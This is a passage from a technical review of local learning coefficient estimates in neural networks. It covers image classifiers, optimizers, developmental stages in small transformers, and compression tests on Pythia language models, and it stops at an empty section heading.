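Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were each associated with a lower LLC estimate and higher test accuracy. Repeating the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with momentum gave very similar results. A stronger L2 penalty was also associated with a lower estimate.

The training loss fell to about zero in most of the runs, so it could not have shown these differences. Two networks that both start from zero loss can still differ in how much their loss rises during sampling.

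Lau and colleagues ran each setting with five random seeds, which varied the initial weights, the course of training and the sampler's noise. They plotted the results with 95 per cent confidence intervals but did not tabulate them. No exact LLC is available for ResNet18, so they interpreted only the ranking of the estimates. The direction of the effect is well supported for this architecture and data set. They did not test whether the training choices interact.

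### Sampler settings and discarded runs

Lau and colleagues chose the sampler settings in a calibration run and, within each experiment, used the same settings for every network and checkpoint. Tuning the sampler separately for each learning rate could have created or hidden a difference between networks. The sampler used batches of 2,048 images, γ = 1 and chains of 2,000 to 3,000 steps, of which only the last 10 per cent counted towards the estimate. The step size was 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the penalty experiments.

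Settings that work for one network can fail for another. Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand. They say these cases were rare and that removing them only widened the confidence intervals, but they don't give a count for each setting. Five seeds for every setting in the table would make 230 training runs, including the repeats, but they report 208 and don't explain the difference. If failures were concentrated at one end of an experiment's range, removing them could have changed the trend. However, chains would probably diverge most often in networks with steep loss surfaces, and discarding their very high estimates would make the trend look weaker.

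In the L2 experiments, as in the modular addition example, the sampler omitted the penalty used in training, so it did not start at a minimum of the loss it was sampling. It could therefore move to parameters with lower loss, which lowers the estimate.

This bias can be large. On a constant slope with a gradient of length g, the drift in these chains would lower the estimate by roughly 1,000g², which is about 10 for a gradient of length 0.1 and about 1,000 for a gradient of length 1. A stronger penalty can leave a steeper slope, so the bias could make the estimates fall as the penalty increases even if the true LLC stayed the same. The L2 results are therefore weaker evidence than the other three.

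### Entropy-SGD on handwritten digits

Lau and colleagues also compared ordinary SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimizer that favours solutions surrounded by a large volume of low-loss settings. Instead of the loss at a single point w*, entropy-SGD tries to minimize the local free energy,

F(w*) = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²) dw.

The integral is large when many weight settings near w* have low loss. For large n, F is about nL_n(w*) + λ log n, so between two solutions with the same training loss, entropy-SGD should tend toward the one with the lower LLC. Entropy-SGD estimates the gradient of F by running a few steps of Langevin sampling around the current weights, much as the LLC estimator does.

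The test network had 1,863,690 parameters and two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Lau and colleagues trained it 80 times with each optimizer on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 512. Training lasted 200 epochs, by which point the network misclassified fewer than 6 training images. For each LLC estimate, they ran four chains of 400 steps with a step size of 10⁻⁵ and γ = 100.

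Entropy-SGD gave lower estimates, as expected. All the estimates were on the order of 1,000, about 0.1 per cent of the maximum possible value, d/2, and they varied very little between runs with the same optimizer.

Entropy-SGD optimizes almost the same quantity that the estimator measures, so the result mainly shows that the estimator responds in the right direction. It doesn't prove that the true LLC was lower. In an ordinary model, the free energy also contains half the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives), so an optimizer can lower it just by finding a minimum with gentler curvature. Such a minimum has the same true LLC, but a short sampling run may give it a lower estimate.

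### Curvature as a rival explanation

Gentler curvature might also explain the ResNet18 results. Suppose the loss in one direction rises as ½hx², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the minimum. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side, so training cannot settle there.

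Long and Bartlett, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, describe experiments in which the largest curvature often grows during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then fluctuates around that value. For the learning rates that Lau and colleagues used, 2/η falls from 400 at η = 0.005 to 10 at η = 0.2.

Small batches tighten the limit because the curvature also varies from batch to batch. Suppose that the curvature for single examples has a standard deviation of c times its mean. With batches of B examples, the average squared distance from the minimum shrinks only if

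h < 2 / [η(1 + c²/B)].

At a learning rate of 0.01 and c = 10, for example, the limit is about 182 for batches of 1,024 and 28 for batches of 16. (The calculation treats one direction in isolation and assumes that every example has its minimum at the same point.)

This explanation fits momentum less well. Without noise, momentum μ raises the curvature limit to 2(1 + μ)/η, so increasing μ from 0 to 0.9 at a learning rate of η = 0.05 raises the limit from 40 to 76. If this limit explained the results, higher momentum should have allowed sharper solutions and higher estimates. But momentum also amplifies the noise from small batches by a factor of about 1/(1 − μ), or ten at μ = 0.9. The explanation therefore works for momentum only if noise limits the curvature more than overshooting does.

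Limiting the curvature of the steepest directions may also not change the LLC estimate much. A direction can add at most 1/2 to the estimate, and at these sampler settings a direction with a curvature of 10 adds nearly that much, so reducing a direction's curvature from 400 to 10 would make almost no difference. The estimate would fall only if the many shallower directions also became flatter, since the chains were too short for those to contribute in full.

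In the networks measured in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026), the direction of largest curvature also accounted for only a small part of the total curvature, typically 12 to 14 per cent of the trace of the Hessian.

The trace is a more plausible alternative to the LLC estimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the LLC estimator resembles an older measure called expected sharpness, the average rise in loss after a random perturbation of the weights. If the perturbations are Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction, this average is approximately half of σ² times the trace. Lau and colleagues argue that their estimator improves on expected sharpness because its perturbations follow the shape of the loss surface, which is not a simple bowl. In a short chain, however, the perturbations in shallow directions are still close to equal, so the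 estimator behaves more like expected sharpness.

Direct comparisons of the trace and the LLC estimate come from other kinds of experiment. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports both for one small language model during training. Related stages of development were visible in both measures, but were clearer in the LLC estimate. This agreement is informative because the trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimator uses gradients at many nearby points, so the two methods are unlikely to make the same errors. In modular addition, the two measures stayed close until the end of grokking and then diverged.

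No published study appears to have measured both across a range of learning rates or batch sizes in an image classifier. Even if one found a strong correlation between them, the learning rate could be responsible. For example, *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* reports that the largest curvature was strongly correlated with another proposed indicator of generalization across many networks, but mostly because the learning rate affected both. The correlation fell sharply once the analysis controlled for the learning rate.

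Similarly, the correlation between the LLC estimate and test accuracy in the ResNet18 experiments doesn't show that a lower LLC improves accuracy, because the learning rate changed both. A better test would compare networks trained with identical settings to see whether those with lower estimates are more accurate, but five seeds per setting are too few for that. Theory doesn't settle the question either, since *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open question whether singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

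### Weight size and training progress

Another possible explanation is that the stronger settings produced larger weights. Standard ResNets follow each convolution with batch normalization, which rescales the layer's output to a fixed spread. Doubling all the weights of such a convolution therefore leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the curvature in those weights by four. As in the modular addition networks, scaling up the weights in this way can lower the estimate without changing the true LLC.

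Training without a penalty makes these weights grow. Because rescaling them has no effect on the loss, the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step with learning rate η and gradient g adds η²‖g‖² to the vector's squared length. The weights therefore grow faster with high learning rates, with small batches, which make the gradients noisier, and with momentum, which makes the steps longer. All three could have lowered the estimate by increasing the weights, but Lau and colleagues do not report how large the weights were.

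They tested whether the estimate can be made independent of this kind of rescaling. In small ReLU networks, they multiplied one layer by a factor and divided the next by the same amount, with factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant. But they had to adjust the sampler's steps by hand to match the rescaling, and the ResNet18 experiments used the ordinary sampler.

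The L2 results are some evidence against this explanation. A penalty shrinks the weights, which should raise the curvature and the estimate, yet the estimate fell. However, the sampler's downhill drift could have outweighed that rise.

The runs also differed in how far training had progressed. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough measure of progress, was 40 times larger at the highest learning rate than at the lowest. High momentum also increased progress, by a factor of up to about ten. Some of the fall in the estimate may therefore reflect extra training, because under cross-entropy the loss surface keeps flattening as predictions become more confident, which can also happen during grokking.

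The batch-size experiment is the best controlled, because every run used the same learning rate and number of steps. Networks trained with batches of 1,024 saw each image about 2,048 times, compared with 32 times for batches of 16. If extra passes through the data lowered the estimate, the large-batch networks should have had the lowest estimates, but they had the highest.

### Adam and SGD

Most practitioners now train large networks with Adam or its variant AdamW, which give each parameter its own step size. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compared Adam with SGD on 10,000 MNIST images, using half of them for training. They varied several training settings and reported averages for each optimizer.

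| Optimizer | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3.1 | 5.8 | 90.4% |
| SGD | 12.5 | 11.8 | 94.1% |

Here the optimizer with the lower estimate had the lower accuracy, the opposite of the ResNet18 pattern. The averages appear to combine runs with very different settings, so they are a poor test of Adam's effect. In a separate experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 50 networks with identical settings and different initial weights, and the estimates ranged only from 18.4 to 23.8. The much wider spread in the table therefore probably comes mainly from the training settings, some of which may have left networks poorly trained.

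They found little correlation between the learning rate and the estimate. They did find a correlation with batch size, but attribute it to the estimator's sensitivity to batch size and not to a change in the network. Their sampling was also much lighter than in the ResNet18 experiments. They used a single chain of 400 steps with γ = 100 and discarded no burn-in, which lowers the estimate.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that Adam changes the geometry in which the network moves, and that the LLC describes the geometry of SGD better. The true LLC of a solution does not depend on which optimizer found it, but Adam could still reach different kinds of solution, or solutions where SGLD works less well.

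They also continued training three small language models for 1,000 steps, once with SGD and once with Adam. For each model, the two final estimates were almost the same (32.0 and 32.1, 76.1 and 77.0, and 39.3 and 40.0). The models had already finished their main training and the learning rate was only 0.00001, so a large difference was unlikely.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker mainly wanted to explain why SGD might favour solutions with a low LLC. They model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which large regions of low loss slow the weights down and trap them. In 500 small networks trained on a simple two-class problem, the solutions did cluster at low LLC estimates. However, the ResNet18 estimates were lowest with small batches and large learning rates, the opposite of the conditions the theory assumes.

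The study of physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation, also used Adam. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* reports an estimate of about 9.5 for batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001. New random initial weights gave the same value. (The stated network, with two hidden layers of 50 units, would have 2,751 parameters if it had two inputs and one output, not the 20,601 given.)

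This apparent lack of any effect is weak evidence about the training settings, because the sampler explored a very wide region. With 256 data points and an assumed noise level of 1, an estimate of 9.5 means the sampled networks had an average squared error of about 0.4. One trained network had an error of about 0.00002, roughly 20,000 times smaller. Sampling over such a wide region could easily hide differences between the trained solutions.

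### Muon and sharpness-aware training

No one appears to have directly compared LLC estimates for AdamW, Muon or sharpness-aware training. Lau and colleagues trained small transformers with AdamW but did not train matching ones with SGD.

Muon is an optimizer that makes each update to a weight matrix equally strong in all the directions it affects. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that this removes a form of simplicity bias. Gradient descent trains deep linear networks in stages when the initial weights are small, but a simplified version of Muon learns every feature at once.

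In one experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, all expressing the same simple rule. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with SGD learned a shared solution that also worked for the other 35, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum for the task. The network trained with simplified Muon fitted the 14 combinations just as well but failed on the other 35, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. By analogy with networks that memorize random tables, it is reasonable to guess that the Muon network also had a higher LLC, but the researchers did not measure it.

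Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even after a small change to its weights that is chosen to raise the loss. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) groups it with entropy-SGD as a method designed to find flat minima, which suggests that it might also lower the LLC estimate. However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that SAM often improves performance while leading to sharper minima by several standard measures. LLC estimates for those networks would help to decide between the two explanations of the ResNet18 results. If the estimates rose with sharpness while test accuracy improved, curvature would be the better explanation. If they fell, the LLC estimate would be measuring something that the sharpness measures miss.

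## Small transformers: estimates along training

No exact LLC is available for a transformer, but researchers can check whether its estimate is repeatable. Lau and colleagues trained a small language model of about 3.36 million parameters with ten random seeds. Its LLC could have been as high as 1.68 million. The ten final estimates were similar, and all were a small fraction of the parameter count. If they had varied widely between seeds, a rise or fall during a single training run would mean little. The agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a sampler with a systematic error would repeat it for every seed.

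A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. In a transformer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Lau and colleagues' model had two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, which in most transformers process each position separately. Several later studies used the same architecture to examine whether the LLC estimate changes when the network learns something new.

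### From a curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimate in two transformers during training. The first was a language model with eight heads in each layer and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text. The second had 51,717 parameters and learned in-context linear regression from sequences of eight examples. Its supply of tasks was unlimited, so it could not memorize them. Carroll and colleagues later studied the same problem with larger models and sequences of 16 examples.

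The estimates for the language model used 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with a step size of 0.001 and nβ of about 22. The paper gives γ as 100 in one place and 200 in another. The estimates for the regression model used 10 chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000. The listed settings imply that nβ and γ were both about 67. Every checkpoint received the same sequence of random noise, which smooths the curve and makes neighbouring checkpoints easier to compare.

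They placed stage boundaries at plateaus in the estimate. The idea comes from Bayesian learning, where the posterior can settle near one solution and then shift to another as data accumulate. A plateau in the estimate might likewise mark a moment when the network has settled. To find the plateaus, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and marked the steps where its slope against the logarithm of the training step was zero. Where the curve flattened but its slope did not reach zero, they marked the flattest point if the slope there was below a chosen threshold. This gave four boundaries, and so five stages, in each model.

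### Five stages in a language model

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form, and the LLC estimate falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
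| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None identified |

To test for the first change, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens) in the training data. The match was closest around step 900, where the cross-entropy was only 0.3 above its lowest possible value. Until then, erasing each token's position information had almost no effect on the loss. After step 900, erasing it raised the loss more and more, and the model became much better at completing common longer sequences (n-grams).

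An induction circuit, which continues repeated text, formed during LM3 and LM4. A previous-token head in the first layer gives each position information about the preceding token. An induction head in the second layer uses this to find where the current token appeared earlier and predict what followed it. Once a text has mentioned an unusual surname, for example, the circuit can complete the name from its first token. As the induction heads formed, predictions late in a text improved relative to early ones, which is a standard measure of in-context learning.

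The stages do not correspond neatly to separate structures. Attention to the previous token rose through both LM3 and LM4, and the heads that later formed the circuit began to work together in LM2, before the circuit had any measurable effect on predictions.

The fall in LM3 is the least understood part of the curve. It came shortly before a visible bump in the loss, and Hoogland and colleagues could only suggest that it involved interactions between heads. They found another unexplained fall in a one-layer version of the model, between steps 400 and 900. That model also learned bigrams by step 900 and then began to use position, but this change was the second boundary in its LLC curve. They identified no change in behaviour at the first boundary.

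### Collapsing weights in the regression model

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict about zero, the best guess without examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples in the sequence |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and the LLC estimate falls |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The estimate keeps falling as more weights shrink towards zero |
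| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | None identified |

The loss curve shows the ends of LR1 and LR2 clearly, but not the later boundaries. Through LR3 and LR4, predictions on typical sequences kept improving while the estimate fell markedly.

Many weights shrank towards zero during this period. Just before the output, a normalization layer multiplies each of 64 internal dimensions by its own weight. A large fraction of these weights fell to nearly zero in LR3 and LR4, so the model's predictions came to depend on only a handful of dimensions. In LR4, the same thing happened in earlier normalization layers, especially the one before the first attention layer. Some attention heads also came to attend to fixed positions regardless of the input. Training included no weight penalty, so the loss did not directly favor smaller weights.

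Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC. If a network stops using a dimension, the weights that feed only that dimension no longer affect its output, and each such weight lowers the LLC by 1/2. They note that this argument requires the collapsed weights to reach exactly zero, whereas in practice they only become small.

The estimate can fall even if no direction has exactly zero curvature, because the sampler's pull toward its starting point reduces the contribution of shallow directions. At these settings, a direction with a curvature of 0.1 contributes only about 9 per cent of its full amount.

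The learning rate may also have contributed to the fall in the estimate. It rose steadily until step 250,000, through all of LR3 and more than half of LR4. In the image classifiers, higher learning rates led to lower estimates, although those networks were trained with SGD and this one with Adam. Repeating the run at a constant rate would show how much of the fall depends on the schedule. The language model's learning rate was constant, so a changing rate cannot explain the fall in its estimate during LM3.

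### Estimating one head at a time

An estimate for the whole network cannot show which part of it changed. Wang and colleagues, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the procedure to single components and single kinds of data:

1. Choose one attention head and freeze every other parameter at its trained value.
2. Run SGLD as usual, but let only the chosen head's parameters move.
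3. Average the rise in loss and multiply it by nβ. The result is the head's weight-refined LLC estimate.
4. To refine by data as well, use one kind of text, such as computer code, both for the sampler's steps and for the recorded losses.

The estimates for separate heads don't add up to the estimate for the network. A head's estimate measures how precisely its weights must be set while the other weights stay fixed. In the two-weight network with ab = 1, each weight has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is frozen, but the LLC of the whole network is also 1/2.

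Wang and colleagues applied the method to the language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They ran four chains of 200 steps with nβ = 30 and γ = 200. Each of the 16 heads has about 32,800 weights, so size cannot explain the differences between their estimates.

They also classified the heads without using the LLC. They replaced each head's output with its average, found the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across 100,000 text samples, and looked for a common pattern. This identified two previous-token heads, one head that attends mostly to the current token, and two induction heads. The other 11 were multigram heads, which memorize common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps between them.

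The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then separated, though heads of the same type mostly had similarly shaped curves. A standard clustering algorithm recovered much of the classification from the curves alone. In the second layer, it separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. In the first layer, it initially grouped one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. That head attended to spaces early in training, so its unusual curve reflected a real difference in how it developed.

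Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, because the standard measures of cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves per layer. This weakens the clustering as evidence. Clusters fitted to this run also sorted most heads correctly in three new runs, which is stronger evidence. However, the method mistook a previous-token head for a current-token head in one new run and failed to single out the current-token head in another.

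In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorized more sequences tended to have higher final estimates. Induction heads, which follow a short general rule, had lower estimates. This resembles the contrast between memorized random tables and modular addition, but here the components are the same size and belong to a single network.

### Code, brackets and a division of labour

The two induction heads had almost the same final estimate on ordinary text. On code, one had a much higher estimate, which suggested that it mattered more for predicting code. Wang and colleagues tested this by disabling each head in turn. Without the head that had the higher estimate, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and other structural symbols. The curves for code also suggested that this head formed several thousand steps after the other, and measurements of in-context learning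 with each head disabled showed the same order.

Comparing two heads on the same data is safer than comparing one head across two data sets. Code and prose can differ in how steeply the loss rises, which changes the estimate for every head. The trained parameters are also unlikely to be a minimum of the loss on code alone, so the definition of the refined LLC does not strictly apply.

The refined estimates also led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. To measure how much each head contributed to simple sequences, they replaced the training data's next tokens with the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only relatively simple patterns. From about LM3 onwards, estimates on these simple predictions dropped relative to those on real text. The drop was especially large in the first layer's multigram heads, even though disabling those heads still harmed multigram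 predictions at the end of training.

Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads had started to support the second layer instead of predicting simple sequences on their own. At step 8,500, one of them helped predict the ends of words such as "transient" and "transformation". By step 50,000, it mainly helped with brackets and similar pairs, as did a head in the second layer. Cutting the connection from the first layer's multigram heads to that second-layer head raised the loss on nested brackets, but by the end of training it had little effect on simple ones. The researchers used the LLC estimates to decide what to examine, then tested for causal effects with interventions.

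### Sorting lists with two heads

A smaller task makes it easier to see why an estimate falls. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer attention-only transformer with two heads on 150,000 lists, each with ten different numbers between 0 and 50 to sort. They could read from the weights which numbers each head attended to and which it copied to the output.

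The loss fell steeply and the LLC estimate rose during the first hundred steps or so. Both then levelled off while the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, the heads divided the numbers into separate blocks, and as they did so the loss fell and the LLC estimate fell moderately. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that the divided arrangement is simpler as well as more accurate. The arrangement also appeared without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though less cleanly.

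Sampling for this network used four chains, with 30,000 steps discarded and another 30,000 kept, nβ of about 82, and γ = 56. Three random seeds gave qualitatively the same results, except that the number of blocks could differ by one.

The estimate also fell slightly in a one-head network, which had no second head to share the work with, so sharing work between heads may not explain all of the fall in the two-head network. Around step 5,900, one head in a three-head network switched from copying a small range of numbers to suppressing the output of the other two. The LLC estimate did not reflect this change, so a flat curve does not guarantee a stable structure.

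Training on lists with a smaller average gap between neighbours in sorted order (2.2 instead of 4.7) led to a different arrangement. The heads first divided the numbers into many small blocks, and the estimate kept falling as one head's blocks shrank. After the estimate reached its minimum, that head began to suppress copying across the whole range while the other did nearly all the sorting.

This network ended with a considerably lower estimate than the one trained on the usual lists, and Urdshals and Urdshals take this as evidence that suppression is the simpler arrangement. But the two estimates use different data, which may explain part of the gap. The sampler settings also differed, but the weaker pull in the second case (γ = 32) should have raised its estimate.

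### When a general method gives way to memorization

Carroll and colleagues studied generalization followed by memorization, the reverse of grokking, in their regression transformers. These models could either memorize a fixed set of M tasks or use ridge regression, which also works on new tasks. They trained each model for 150,000 steps and tested it on new tasks throughout.

With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the model specialized. With 256 tasks, it rose only partway by the end of training. The loss began to rise later when there were more tasks to memorize.

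| Training tasks (M) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |

Carroll and colleagues attribute the detour to the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free-energy formula. Memorizing a finite set of tasks always gives the lower expected loss, so the detour should appear only if memorizing also has the higher LLC.

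The estimates for the two methods cross at roughly 6 to 16 tasks, which fits this prediction well. Models with 6 or 8 tasks made a partial detour, and those with 16 made a full one. This agreement is better evidence than a match between two training curves, because it concerns the value of M at which the behaviour should begin. However, it comes from one random seed and uses fully trained models as stand-ins for the two methods.

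The theory is much worse at predicting timing. By step 14,700, the model with 128 tasks had seen about 15 million sequences. With that many data points, a loss difference of about 0.001 outweighs an LLC difference of 1,000. The actual loss difference is much larger, because a model can recognize one of 128 known tasks from a few examples but needs about eight examples to work out eight unknown weights. A Bayesian learner would therefore have switched to memorizing far earlier. The learning rate was also still rising at every turning point in the table, so the step numbers partly reflect the learning-rate schedule.

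The theory also implies that every model trained on a finite number of tasks should eventually memorize them, but the models trained on at least 362 tasks did not. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may have lacked capacity or training time, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning in this respect. They add that a trade-off between loss and complexity does not explain transitions in which complexity falls, as it does in grokking. The falls in the language model, the regression model and the list-sorting network are hard to explain for the same reason.

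### How firm the stage boundaries are

The plateau rule is automatic once someone has chosen the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the threshold. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are sensitive to all four. They describe finding the boundaries first and then searching for changes in behaviour and structure to validate them. They do not report fixing the rule before seeing any behavioural results, and they do not test how often such changes would line up with arbitrary boundaries. With enough measures, a researcher could probably find some change in almost any long stretch of training.

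The clearest matches are with changes that earlier research gave reason to expect, such as the formation of induction heads. LM5 and LR5 match no identified change. Some changes inside LR2 also produced no boundary. Around step 23,000, for instance, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in a sequence.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five seeds. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 split into further stages. The regression models went through the same five stages in every run, with very little variation. Some of the three extra language-model runs by Wang and colleagues had no LM3, meaning that the estimate for the whole network never fell at that point. The estimates for the multigram heads still began to fall after LM2 in every run, so this fall seems more consistent across runs than the one in the whole-network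 estimate.

The sampler's settings also move the stage boundaries. Wang and colleagues re-estimated the original language model on several kinds of text with a slightly higher nβ. The fall in LM3 flattened out on some of them, and on others it ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 instead of from 6,500 to 8,500, starting earlier by half the stage's original length. They attribute these shifts mainly to the settings, not to the text.

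Other measures show some of the stage boundaries. In the language model, the trace of the Hessian (the total curvature of the loss) showed the ends of LM1 and LM3 but not the end of LM2, and it kept rising after LM4, when the LLC estimate had mostly stopped increasing. In the regression model, the trace and the largest curvature showed only one of the four boundaries, while the loss curve showed two.

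This comparison favours the LLC because the boundaries are defined as plateaus in the LLC estimate and therefore all appear in it. A fair test would start from changes in behaviour, date each one independently, and compare how closely each measure matches those dates.

In the regression model, the LLC estimate gave different information from curvature. Both curvature measures began to fall around step 20,000, while the estimate was still rising, and began to rise around step 120,000, while the estimate was still falling. For single heads, the estimate has less of an advantage over other measures. Wang and colleagues found that the heads ranked in a similar order at the end of training by LLC estimate, by Hessian trace, and by the damage from replacing a head's output with its output on a different text. The replacement method also takes less compute and needs no sampler.

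### What the estimate means before training ends

Almost every point on these curves comes from a network that has not reached a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues call it surprising that the method works at all far from a minimum.

The strong pull towards the checkpoint accounts for much of the estimates' stability. On a constant slope with a gradient of length g, the sampler drifts downhill until the pull stops it, which lowers the estimate by (nβ)²g²/γ. The reduction is about 5g² for the language model with γ = 100, half that with γ = 200, and about 67g² for the regression model. A gradient of length 1 would therefore hardly affect an estimate in the hundreds for the language model but could distort one for the regression model.

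Directions in which the loss curves downwards also reduce the estimate. With γ = 100 and nβ = 22, the pull towards the checkpoint can hold the sampler in place only if the downward curvature is less than about 4.5. The same pull suppresses shallow upward directions, so a direction needs a curvature of about 4.5 to contribute half its full amount. The estimate at a checkpoint is therefore best read as a measure of how many directions are steep, minus a correction for any directions in which the loss decreases.

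Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the estimate might be the true LLC of a different loss function, one that has a critical point at the current parameters. Furman and Lau built such a function for linear networks by replacing the training labels with the network's own outputs. The same approach could be used to test the transformer curves, since it would make every checkpoint a minimum by construction. If the plateaus stayed in place, distance from a minimum would not be their cause.

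Wang and colleagues ran a similar test for curvature. At each checkpoint of the language model, they generated text from the model and measured the trace of the Hessian on that text, where the current parameters minimize the loss. This trace was noisier than the trace on real text, but its curve over training had largely the same shape. The rises and falls in total curvature, at least, do not seem to come from measuring the network before it has finished training.

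## Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters: size, training time and compressibility

The largest networks with published LLC estimates are the Pythia models, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 for the study of training. EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same text in the same order, so models of different sizes have processed the same data at any given training step. It published 154 checkpoints of each model.

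Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints, which run to step 143,000, because the original training runs seemed to become unstable. They wanted to test their argument that a model with a higher LLC is harder to compress.

### Estimates in the hundreds at every size

The estimate rose smoothly with training in the six models with at least 160 million parameters, but less regularly in the three smallest, which have 14, 31 and 70 million. The larger models did not show the kind of fall that Hoogland and colleagues found in their two-layer language model. However, Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, so by step 2,000 they had trained on about 4 billion, nearly as many as the two-layer model trained on in total. Similar early stages could have passed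 before the first measurement.

The estimates were in the hundreds at every size, although the largest model has about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. An estimate of 300 would be 0.004 per cent of the maximum, d/2, for the smallest model and less than 0.00001 per cent for the largest. Urdshals and colleagues list these values among the problems with current practice and call them unrealistic for large networks.

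The estimates are not a safe basis for ranking the models by complexity, because the sampler's step size fell from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. Models with at least a billion parameters also had half as many sampling steps. In plain SGLD with these settings, a weight that doesn't affect the loss would typically end up about 0.06 from its starting value in the smallest model and 0.017 in the largest. The loss in a shallow direction rises with the square of the distance, so the same direction would add about a twelfth as much to the largest model's estimate as to the smallest's. The sampler also adapted each weight's steps to the recent size of its gradients, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor, which made longer chains slow to run.

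Comparisons within one model are safer because its sampler settings stayed the same throughout training. Even then, the sampler may have moved very far from the trained solution. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the loss rose by 3.3 on average, and an estimate of 300 means it rose by 10. A model that gave each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. If the estimator used the same loss per token as the compression tests, the sampled networks had lost much or all of their ability to predict text.

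*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a similar problem in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. At such distances, the estimate can rise simply because the trained model has improved. If the loss of the sampled networks stayed the same, each 0.1 drop in the trained model's loss would add 3 to the estimate.

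### How the compression test works

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to a limited set of values, so that each weight takes fewer bits to store. Urdshals and colleagues tested each checkpoint as follows:

1. Choose a range m and an even number n_q, and space n_q − 1 allowed values evenly from −m to m. One of them is zero.
2. Round every weight to the nearest allowed value. Weights beyond the range become m or −m.
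3. Search for the m that gives the rounded model the lowest loss.
4. Record how far this loss is above the original model's.
5. Find the smallest n_q that keeps the increase to 0.5 or less. This is the critical n_q, and a higher value means that the model is harder to compress.

With n_q = 16 and m = 0.7, for example, the 15 allowed values are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.7.

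Urdshals and colleagues chose a limit of 0.5 because the loss curves bent sharply near there. This limit allows a lot of damage by practical standards, since a model that reaches it has a geometric mean probability for the correct token about 39 per cent lower than before. Other limits gave curves of similar shape.

They then plotted the critical n_q of each checkpoint against its LLC estimate and fitted a separate straight line for each model. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the fits had an R² of 0.98 or more, so each line accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation in the critical n_q. Urdshals and colleagues showed the excluded checkpoints as faint points but gave no rule for choosing them, and leaving out points that are far from a line improves the fit.

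### Factorization, noise and pruning

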